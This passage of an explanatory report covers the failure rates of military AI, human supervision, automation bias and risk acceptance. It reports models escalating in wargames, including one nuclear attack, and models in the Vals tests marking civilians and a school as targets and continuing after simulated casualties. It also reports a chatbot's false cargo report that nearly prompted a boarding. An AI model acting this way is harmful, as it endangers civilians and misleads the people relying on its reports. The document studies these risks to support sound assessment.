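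Anduril is right that three incidents do not give a failure rate without the number of launches or hours. The same gap weakens its own defence, because the thousands of tests it cites cover all its products, not just boats. A rate from these trials might also be higher or lower than the rate in the field. Engineers repair faults after a trial, which should lower the later rate, but a combat patrol may lack the tow boats and technicians that trials have nearby. The reported causes are more useful to an assessor than the number of incidents, because testing each program on its own may not reveal that two programs fail to communicate or that a person can send an unintended command.

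By 2026, the Navy was using BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), on patrols in its campaign against Iran. Newsbeast's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek news report, quotes a military spokesman's figures of more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles for these patrols. If no boat had a serious failure in that time, the record would rule out only rates above about one per 150 hours. The average speed was about five knots, so the record may include little fast movement near other vessels, when collisions are most likely. Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, another Greek report, says that the boats had so far done only surveillance and that one had recently been put out of action in a test in the Middle East.

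*US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise. Hours on surveillance patrols are useful evidence about an armed GARC's engine and steering, but much weaker evidence about how often the vessel would contribute to an unintended engagement.

### Testing by subgroup

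A disaggregated test reports a separate error rate for each subgroup. The navy can then use these rates to recalculate the average for any new mix of traffic, such as the mix in the strait. It can also direct developers to collect pictures of the vessels the classifier gets wrong most often.

Failure rates are imprecise for groups with few test examples. A random test of 3,000 contacts would include about 60 unfamiliar vessels. If the classifier mislabelled three of them, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The overall rate in the strait could then be from about 2 to 28 false labels per 1,000 contacts. Testers can narrow the range by deliberately collecting more unfamiliar vessels, then weighting each group's results by its share of real traffic.

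Somebody also has to choose the groups. Kroll and Berzins stress that data have no natural division into groups, and they doubt that automatic sorting can replace expert knowledge. A sailor may know that local fishing boats carry tall poles in tuna season, which a data analyst might never think to test for. Testers cannot avoid the choice by testing every combination of conditions, because there are too many. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light, ten types of vessel and three distances make 600 groups. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each would take 1.8 million contacts without a failure, or 15 years of the fleet's traffic.

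### Operating limits

A navy can also restrict the classifier to conditions that the tests covered. Kroll and Berzins call safety arguments that rely on such restrictions conditional, because they hold only while stated assumptions are true. For example, engineers can guarantee that a program will respond within a fixed time if requests arrive no faster than a stated rate. Without that limit, they could not guarantee a response time, because enough requests will overwhelm any computer.

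The navy can use the subgroup rates to set a limit on the share of unfamiliar vessels in the traffic the patrol ships encounter. If it will tolerate at most 2 false labels per 1,000 contacts, that limit is about 4%. Above it, a separate program could switch off the "hostile" label and alert the crew.

Such limits tend to make the tool unavailable when the crew most wants it. An opponent can also create the conditions that turn the classifier off. Kroll and Berzins therefore ask for planned alternatives, such as backup systems and crew procedures, for when the assumptions fail. They also warn that people who exceed a limit a few times without harm may come to regard doing so as safe. A captain who leaves the label on during three foggy nights without trouble still has very little evidence that it is safe to do so on a fourth.

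### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An operating limit and a count of unfamiliar vessels both depend on noticing that a vessel is unfamiliar. Developers can add a detector that compares each picture with the training data and withholds the label if the picture is too different. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar vessels and, by mistake, 5% of familiar ones. The fleet's false "hostile" labels would fall from 120 a year to about 33 in home waters, and from 1,090 to about 225 in the strait. The strait would still produce nearly twice as many false labels as home waters did without the detector.

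This calculation assumes that the classifier is at least as accurate on the unfamiliar vessels that the detector misses as on those it catches. That may be optimistic, because a vessel that closely resembles the training pictures can cause both programs to err. Adversarial examples pose the same problem because many closely resemble ordinary inputs. In 2021, Berzins still listed early warning of conditions outside a system's training as a question for further research.

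The detector also creates work. In home waters, it would flag about 33 vessels per ship each month, three quarters of them familiar. In the strait, it would flag about 100, and the watch officer would have to identify each one without the classifier's help.

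## How much human supervision lowers the frequency

The patrol ships' safety depends heavily on people. Watch officers let through 6 of the 120 false "hostile" labels a year, and later checks reduce those to 0.06 wrong shots a year. An assessor can treat each check like any other safeguard and give it a miss rate, the share of the machine's errors that the person fails to catch.

Ordinary service provides little evidence about this miss rate. The 120 false labels come to one per ship every two months. If four officers on each ship take turns on watch, each encounters one or two a year, which is too few to tell a 5% miss rate from a 50% one.

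### Approval and veto

A person may have to approve each action ("in the loop"), as with Scharre's semi-autonomous weapons, or may only be able to stop the system ("on the loop"), as with his supervised weapons. Hobbs and Li consider approval suitable when there is plenty of time between decisions, as in route planning. On-the-loop supervision suits tasks in which a person may be too slow to approve every step.

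If a patrol ship's gun needs an officer's approval to fire, it won't fire while the officer is distracted by a radio call, but if it fires unless the officer vetoes the shot, the same distraction lets the shot go ahead. The miss rate for a veto therefore includes errors that go through because the officer is busy, absent or cut off from the system.

To catch an error under either arrangement, an officer needs four things:

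- **Attention.** The officer has to notice that this label may be wrong.
- **Time.** The officer has to check the label and respond before the gun fires.
- **Independent information.** A second look at the same blurred camera picture adds little, whereas a radio call to the vessel may settle the matter.
- **Authority.** The officer must be able to stop the shot, and must be willing to do so with a captain waiting.

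All four conditions must hold for an officer to catch an error, so the officer's success rate is lower than the rate for any single condition. To miss only 5% of errors, an officer would need each condition to hold about 98.7% of the time, given that the earlier ones held. If the gun fired ten seconds after a "hostile" label and officers needed longer than that in 40% of cases, they would miss at least 40% of the errors, however attentive they were.

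Faster targeting can leave less time for each check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets with AI. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This saves staff but also leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

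People can also cause a wrong shot by overriding a correct identification. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The patrol-ship chain leaves out this kind of error. If crews overrode the label and fired on 1 in 2 million correctly labelled civilian vessels, they would add about 0.06 wrong shots a year and double the total.

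### Errors with a shared cause

The chain multiplies the number of false labels by the officers' average miss rate. This gives the right answer only if officers catch the classifier's errors as often as they catch errors in general.

Suppose there is haze 10% of the time, and instructors test the officers by inserting false labels at random moments. The officers catch all of them in clear air and miss half of them in haze, so they miss 5% on average. But the classifier itself produces false labels only in haze. The officers therefore miss half of its 120 false labels a year, and 60 reach the captain instead of 6. If the later checks still miss 1% of these, the fleet fires on 0.6 civilian vessels a year, ten times the original estimate.

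In the earlier fog example, two human checks failed together. Here a person and a machine do, and the error is easier to overlook because different teams usually test them. The general formula is:

share of contacts on which both fail = mean(m) × mean(h) + cov(m, h)

In each condition, m is the classifier's false-label rate and h is the officers' miss rate. The covariance, cov(m, h), measures how much they rise and fall together. In the haze example, the product of the means is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, and the covariance adds 0.00045.

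The covariance can also be negative. An unusual paint scheme might cause a classifier to make an error that any sailor would notice, and the officers would then catch more of the classifier's errors than their average performance suggests. A navy can make this more likely by giving officers information that the classifier lacks.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even with good information, people may accept a machine's answer against the evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls this tendency to rely too much on an automated system "automation bias".

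*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then identified ten more in which some features were partly or fully hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

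After most of these answers, participants received advice and were told it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

People changed their answers 23% of the time, and more often when the pictures were harder. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice picture right followed AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right.

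These rates measure how often participants changed their answers, which was sometimes the right thing to do. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the 5 practice pictures, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how often a trained operator would miss its errors.

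Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main results come from the easier pictures, which participants could identify correctly without help.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
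| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a modelled share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% (range 4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (range 15.0% to 21.3%) |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was correct, as a share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3% is closer to a miss rate than the 3.9%, which also counts rounds in which the advice was right. But it leaves out rounds in which the cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same wrong answer. The cadet had no reason to switch, so these rounds did not count as automation bias. The cadets misidentified 23% of the practice pictures. If they did as badly in the counted rounds, roughly 30% of the rounds with wrong advice ended in a wrong answer. A navy that used 8.3% in its risk estimate would then leave out most of the misses.

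Many of the cadets' apparent rejections of correct advice in the last row may be rounds in which they had already given the right answer and kept it. The cadets' 516 counted rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, about 520. Kahn and colleagues instead interpret the row as a reluctance to follow correct advice, which they found equally common in both groups.

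The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how a patrol ship's crew would miss an attack boat labelled civilian.

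Officers' miss rates also depend on how often the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a new classifier cut the fleet's false labels from 120 to 12 a year, but the officers relaxed and missed 20% of them instead of 5%. The number reaching the captain would fall from 6 a year to 2.4, a factor of 2.5, although the number of false labels fell by a factor of 10.

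Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect. If the fleet meets only 12 hostile vessels a year, at least ten of every eleven "hostile" labels are false. Officers who learn this may start to ignore the label, which would protect ferries but endanger the ship. According to Hobbs and Li, high false-alarm rates can lead operators to turn a system off. The navy therefore needs two miss rates, one for each kind of wrong label.

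### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Supervision is even harder when a person has to take over the controls. The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain involved no AI, but it shows how a crew can lose track of who is controlling a ship.

Early on 21 August, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait. At 5:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold course while adjusting speed. He ordered a second sailor, at the "lee helm" station next to the helmsman, to take over the throttles. According to the Navy's report, quoted in Paradies (2017), the crew inadvertently moved the steering to the lee helm as well, and nobody on watch knew. The helmsman no longer had control and thought the steering had failed.

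The steering still worked, but from the other station. The crew then tried to slow the ship, but the two throttles were not linked, and only the port propeller slowed. Professional Mariner gives the shaft speeds as 44 revolutions a minute to port and 87 to starboard, a difference that pushed the ship to port. Meanwhile, according to Gizmodo, control of the steering moved from the lee helm to a backup station at the stern, then to the helm, and back to the stern. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, found that a brief port rudder input from the stern station also helped turn the destroyer into the tanker's path.

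The ships collided at 5:24. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* reports that ten sailors died, 48 were injured, and the destroyer sustained over $100 million in damage. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* estimates the total at over $223 million.

Of the four things a supervisor needs, the captain clearly had authority. The crew also had some time, since they could still have avoided the collision 30 seconds before it happened, according to the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’: Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*. But they did not know which station was steering or what each propeller was doing.

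Kroll and Berzins called this crew trained and experienced, but according to gCaptain, the Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the control console during a steering emergency. Professional Mariner reports that the crew never pressed an override button because they misunderstood what it did. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

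The steering system was in a backup manual mode at the time, which allowed one station to take control without the other's agreement. The NTSB later recommended that destroyers with this bridge system normally use its computer-assisted modes. Manual control was the less protected option here, so designers should not assume that handing control to a person puts a system in a safe state.

The collision suggests that handovers should be counted as a separate source of risk, though one case is too few to estimate how often they fail. The detector of unfamiliar vessels described earlier would withhold about 100 labels per ship each month in the strait, creating 24,000 small handovers a year across the fleet. If officers mishandled only 1 in 1,000, they would make 24 mistakes a year, four times the number of false labels they let through in the original chain. The navy could lower that rate with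 a display that clearly shows when an officer has to identify a vessel alone and requires the officer to acknowledge it.

### Lost skill, recovery training and early warning

Berzins reports that the Naval Postgraduate School team was surprised to find handovers behind many accidents with autopilots in aircraft and cars. In these accidents, the automatic system met conditions it could not handle and returned control to a person who did not know what was happening. Students then found Navy examples and also noticed that people who supervise an autopilot get little practice in manual control, so their skills decline.

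Kroll and Berzins connect this with a known paradox of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, fewer people are responsible for more of the system's output. They matter more when something goes wrong, but they know less about the state of the system and have had less practice. Boredom also makes them less alert. A guard who watches camera screens all night, for example, comes to expect that nothing will happen and may overlook the one event that matters.

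The team recommended recovery training, in which operators practise responding to a variety of failures while the autopilot handles routine conditions. It also recommended an early warning when the system detects unusual conditions, so that the operator can concentrate before a crisis develops and the most experienced person available can take the controls. Berzins gives no figures for how much either would reduce accidents. A system that warns sooner will usually also give more false warnings, and operators may stop responding to them.

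Recovery training could also provide the missing data on miss rates. If instructors inserted five false labels a month on each patrol ship, with the gun disconnected, they would have 1,200 trials a year. Sixty misses would put the average miss rate between about 4% and 6%. If all 60 occurred in the 120 trials held in haze, the miss rate in haze would be between about 41% and 59%, and the navy would have found the shared weakness before it led to a wrong shot. Officers who expect a drill may be more alert than usual, so the true rates could be higher.

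### Whether to credit supervision before measuring it

Many engineers accept imperfect AI in weapons mainly because humans supervise it. Berzins wrote in 2021 that AI would not be trustworthy enough for full autonomy in weapon systems in the foreseeable future, so people and machines would have to work as teams. Nagy and Miller use supervision to lower a learned function's criticality rating, which exempts it from the code check.

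Their method, interdependence analysis, lists each task and uses colours to rate how well the machine and the person could each perform it. Green means the performer can do the task reliably, and red means they can't do it at all. Analysts then look for tasks that only one of them can do, and for ways to let the person observe the machine, predict its next step and redirect it. In the package-carrying robot example, the user can check the recipient by eye, take over the steering or abort the delivery. The method is a sensible way to find missing controls, but Nagy and Miller call the colour ratings subjective. A green rating is also not evidence that a tired user would press the abort button in time.

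Kroll and Berzins object that the usual argument for human supervision leaves out a large body of research. Supervisors are often ineffective because they confuse the system's modes, depend on it too much, tire of its alarms or lose their skills. Kroll and Berzins consider these problems manageable, but only if designers know how each one arises in a particular system. Some researchers believe that a well-designed interface can keep operators alert. Others argue that automation changes the work itself, so dividing tasks between people and machines cannot solve the problem. Kroll and Berzins expect the answer to lie between these two views.

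Most cadets in the experiment resisted wrong advice, so a human check can remove many errors. But the cadets' miss rate was well above the 5% assumed for the patrol ships, even though their task was simple and had no distractions. The evidence justifies including people in the design, but not assuming a low miss rate without testing them.

Until the navy has tested its officers, it could calculate the risk as if they caught no errors. If the later checks still missed 1% of errors, the fleet would fire on 1.2 civilian vessels a year, 20 times the original estimate. That 1% is also an assumption about people, so the navy needs to treat the later checks the same way until it has tested them.

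## Measuring failure rates of language models in military tasks

The patrol ships' classifier does one job, and testers can count how often it makes a mistake. A general-purpose language model is harder to assess because it can do many jobs. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and most recent models also accept pictures, so the same model can translate a radio message, summarise a report or look for vehicles in a photograph. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

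### No fixed task and no agreed failure

Suppose the navy adds a language model to its patrol ships. One officer asks it whether a ferry's route looks suspicious, another has it summarize 40 intelligence reports, and a third uses it to draft a radio warning. The right answers and the possible harm differ for each request. Testers can't write down the operational profile in advance, because officers will find new uses once they have the tool.

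People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Suppose an officer shows a model a picture of an attack boat next to a ferry. If the model marks the attack boat, the navy has the answer it wanted, but the company that made the model may see a breach of its rules. Anthropic, for example, bars customers from using its Claude models to build targeting software, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. If the model refuses to answer, the company is satisfied but the navy has a tool that doesn't work. A single "failure rate" could count either outcome as a failure, so testers should count refusals, correct answers and wrong answers separately.

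The developers' own safety tests provide little evidence of how often language models fail in military tasks. Opinio Juris notes that the leading companies set most of their own standards, and that the tests they rely on before selling a model don't cover international law or support for military decisions. Developers also replace their models often, and each new version needs a new test record.

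Testers usually substitute repeated trials for a conventional reliability test. They run one scenario many times and report the share of runs with an unwanted output. The same request can produce different answers because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reported share estimates the failure rate only for that scenario, wording and model version.

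### The 2024 wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 preprint by Rivera and colleagues, was an early and widely reported use of this method. According to Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024), the team put five models in charge of fictional countries without telling them they were in a simulation. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. The team ran three scenarios, in which the models could choose moves ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack.

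Most of the models escalated, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. None showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the commercial version's safety training, launched a full nuclear attack in one simulation.

These results are hard to turn into a failure rate. Salon reports an "escalation rate" of 256% for GPT-3.5, which made the most aggressive moves. A share of runs can't exceed 100%, so this figure must describe growth in a score rather than how often the model started a war. The models' explanations are no better as evidence. One model produced the opening text of "Star Wars" when asked why it had opened peace talks. When a model is asked for its reasons, it generates more text, which may not describe what led to the move.

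Wargames also contain fewer independent trials than turns, because an early threat can start an arms race that shapes every later turn. The 20 turns of a game count as a single trial of whether a war breaks out, just as 30 video frames of one vessel count as a single trial.

All five models are long obsolete, so the results are out of date. But the study shows how a model's choices can build on one another over a series of decisions, which a test of single questions would miss.

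### The Vals AI targeting tests

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published by Vals AI on 17 November 2026, tested much newer models from eight companies. Vals is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government. The tests covered three settings: single pictures from drones, a longer drone survey of a battlefield, and satellite pictures of a real town.

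For the first setting, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, villages, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked the models to mark military targets. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship, marked at least one target in 71% of its responses, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%.

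Those percentages measure compliance, and many of the marks may have been correct. A correct mark would be a failure for a company that forbids targeting but not for an army looking for tanks. Vals AI also found that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, which would be a failure for both. In one scene, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around about 14 separate civilians.

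In the drone survey, the models reported whether people were visible at each location. Each time a model reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model received a picture of the result. Most models continued after seeing casualties. In a run that Vals AI published, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surveyed all 30 locations and received pictures of the aftermath following 20 of its reports. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report, describes a case in which Opus 5.5 refused to continue only after helping to identify six people for strikes, including two small children.

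As in the wargames, the answers within one run depend on each other. After one strike, Kimi K3.1 Pro's written reasoning included "I need same response". The number of strikes before the model stops would be a better measure than the share of positive answers, and it is close to Scharre's damage potential.

Refusals were uncommon in the tests, and no separate safety filter blocked a request. Results changed with the framing of the request, so each rate applies only to the wording used to measure it.

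The tests measured models' answers, not the performance of weapon systems. Vals AI did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether they follow the laws of war, or how they would perform within the US military's own procedures. The researchers used commercial models, and UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* points out that companies might supply different versions to armed forces. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the tests assessed image recognition rather than competence in any real operation, but the company called the results unacceptable and said it was adding safeguards.

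General-purpose models are also inconvenient for real-time targeting because they are too slow and too large for a drone's onboard computer. UA.News reports that Vals saw a more immediate risk in using them to label large amounts of combat video, which developers could use to train smaller targeting programs. Suppose a language model labelled all the pictures for the patrol ships' classifier and wrongly marked one type of ferry as hostile. The error would be in both the training and test pictures, so the classifier could repeat it and still get a perfect score.

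Vals also compared old and new versions of the same product. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target on satellite pictures in 6% of responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%, according to NDTV. A navy that tested one version and installed its successor could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how often the model would mark targets.

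### What 32 trials can show

The satellite pictures showed Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military compound. A missile strike on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people at the school, mostly children. Vals attributes the strike to the United States, and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to do the same.

The Vals tests provide no evidence about what caused the strike, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target in 69% of Tests* notes that they did not establish that any tested model had a part in it. Former officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) blamed human-compiled, outdated data rather than AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found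 that an analyst's note had been missed and that systems didn't exchange information. Bloomberg named overreliance on the AI functions of the Maven targeting system as one factor. Maven's maker, Palantir, replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

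The researchers used pictures from 2024 and 2025, years after a wall was built between the school and the compound. They asked each model to mark military targets with points or boxes, in some cases no more than three. A trial counted as a failure if a point fell inside the school's outline or a box covered the building. This rule affects the result because a carelessly drawn box around the compound might also cover the school.

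Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. Its true rate for these requests could be higher or lower, since another 32 trials would probably give a different count. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate p that satisfies:

|22/32 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/32)

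The square root is the standard error, the typical chance error in a share from 32 trials when the true rate is p. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Solving for p gives a range of 51% to 82%. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that marks the school about half the time from one that marks it four times in five. The same share in 1,000 trials would have given a range of 66% to 72%.

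OpenAI's three models never marked the school when asked plainly. For zero failures in 32 trials, the failure-free bound described earlier is 1 − 0.05^(1/32), so each model could still have a failure rate of almost 9%. Pooling the 96 trials lowers the bound to about 3%, but only for the average of the three models. A simpler textbook formula, which replaces p under the square root with the observed share, would give an unrealistic range of 0% to 0%, as if 32 trials had proved the failure impossible. A score of zero also doesn't show whether a model recognised the school or declined to mark anything, and a navy would need to know which.

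The gap between models is easier to establish than the exact rates. NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school twice as often as any model from another company. If the runner-up marked it 11 times, the difference is 34 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 11 to 57, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Still, in a large comparison, the worst model's measured failure rate is probably somewhat higher than its true rate. If 14 models all had a true rate of 50% and were tested 32 times each, the highest measured rate would average about 65%.

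None of these ranges covers the largest uncertainty, which is that every trial used the same school. The model might mark nearly all schools next to military sites, or there might be something about the pictures of Minab that misleads it. More trials on the same pictures can't settle this. If testers use k schools and make m requests for each, the standard error of the average rate is:

√(B²/k + W/(k × m))

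B is the standard deviation of the true rate from one school to another, and W is the average variance of a single answer about a given school. Suppose a model marks schools 30% of the time on average and B is also 30 percentage points, which makes W 0.12. The standard error of the estimated average rate across schools is 31 points if all 32 requests are about one school, but only 8 points if each is about a different school.

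Testers of language models can easily choose the less informative test, which is repeating the same request, because a computer can do that thousands of times overnight. People need months to find 1,000 different sites and establish what stood at each one on the day its picture was taken.

### From a benchmark score to a frequency in use

Even an accurate failure rate on a test does not show how often a model will fail in service. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test requests for AI models. Of these, 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on the share of answers that passed or failed. Benchmarks typically reported that share without a range of uncertainty. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Most benchmarks measure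 neither the probability nor the severity of a mishap, which MIL-STD-882E uses to assess risk.

A pass rate leaves out how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

frequency in use = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The prevalence is the share of real requests that belong to the tested category. The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using prevalences from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common. By the formula, the model would respond with forbidden material on self-harm to about 1 in 90,000 of all requests and with forbidden sexual content to about 1 in 110, or about 800 times as often.

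(The 1 in 110 comes from putting the published inputs into the formula. The paper prints a figure about an eighth as large, and its figure for violence and extremism doesn't follow from the formula either. These look like arithmetical mistakes and don't affect the argument.)

The Minab result should also be converted into an expected number of errors per year. Suppose an army has a model examine 20,000 satellite pictures a year and 1 in 1,000, or 20 pictures, shows a school next to a military site. If the model wrongly marks such schools 69% of the time, the army should expect about 14 errors a year, with a range of 10 to 16 based on the 32 trials. A model that never marked the school in the test could still make almost two errors a year. Both estimates assume that all 20 sites resemble Minab, and they depend as much on how often such pictures occur as on the test score. A force that fights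 mainly at sea might have such a picture once in several years.

The formula counts answers rather than mishaps, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. For a wrong mark to lead to a mishap in the army's case, someone would have to accept it, put it on a target list and order the strike. Each of these steps needs its own rate, as in the chain from a false label to a wrong shot.

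The review also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks covered only failures that somebody had already defined. Five covered well-known problems that safety tests rarely include, such as distribution shift, and two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. A benchmark of harmful requests would probably not include an ordinary question about a ship's cargo.

### The false report about a Chinese vessel

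Such a question nearly led to an armed boarding in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported the case on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources.

An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

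Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked at the report more closely, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They found that its contents came from AI and that the cargo identification was wrong, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

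The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not comment. It is not publicly known what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the boarding.

The boarding never happened, so the actual harm was negligible, but a navy that also grades near misses by the harm they could credibly have caused would rate this one catastrophic. Going back to the underlying information caught the error. Readers could not have spotted it from the report's appearance, because the second use of AI had made the report look like any other.

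Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this one case, because the number of failures and the exposure are both unknown. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. One near miss among that many prompts would fall in the Improbable band, but the analyst may have used a different tool. Prompts would also be a poor unit of exposure, since many of them could never lead to a boarding. The number of AI-assisted intelligence reports that reach a commander would be more useful.

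Checking those reports takes time. In tests of intelligence analysis that Anthropic published in 2026, a typical set of documents was about 37,000 words long. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 2.5 hours just to read it, while its Claude Mythos Preview model produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. If someone had to read every document to check the assessment, most of the time saved would be lost. Anthropic regards the results as suggestive rather than as a measure of performance in realistic settings.

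A command could instead recheck a random sample of its AI-assisted reports. Tracing 300 reports to their sources each year, at 2.5 hours per report, would take 750 hours. If the checkers found no false central claims, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. A command that issued 10,000 such reports a year might still be sending out as many as 100 with a false central claim.

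## From the estimate to the decision to use the system

Once a safety team has estimated how severe a mishap would be and how often it would happen, someone has to decide whether to accept the risk, restrict the system's use or refuse it. In US practice, a matrix combines the two estimates into a risk level, which determines how senior the decision-maker must be.

### The risk matrix and the officials who accept risk

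The matrix in MIL-STD-882E combines the severity category with the probability level.

| Probability level | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

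The standard, catalogued as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), leaves the choice of who accepts each level of risk to the Department of Defense's 5000 series of instructions. Under these, the head of acquisition in each service accepts High risks, a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious risks, and the programme manager accepts the rest. In November 2025 the department began to replace programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", so the official who accepts Serious risks may now have a different title.

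Officials may have to accept the same risk several times. A 2012 Department of Defense briefing treats a test, the fielding of a system and the period after fielding as separate occasions for accepting risk.

The patrol ships' estimated rate of 0.00025 wrong shots per ship-month falls in the Remote category. Firing on a ferry is catastrophic, so the risk is Serious and the decision to accept it goes to the programme executive officer. If the safety team had calculated the rate per contact instead of per ship-month, the programme manager, whose job is to deliver the classifier on time, could have accepted the risk alone.

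The table applies the matrix to other invented cases from earlier sections.

| How the navy uses the classifier | Wrong shots a year | Per ship-month | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home waters in peacetime | 0.06 | 0.00025 | Remote | Serious |
| The same, without credit for the watch officers' check | 1.2 | 0.005 | Occasional | High |
| A strait where 20% of vessels are unfamiliar | 0.55 | 0.0023 | Occasional | High |
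| War | 10 | 0.042 | Probable | High |
| Automatic gun | 12 | 0.05 | Probable | High |

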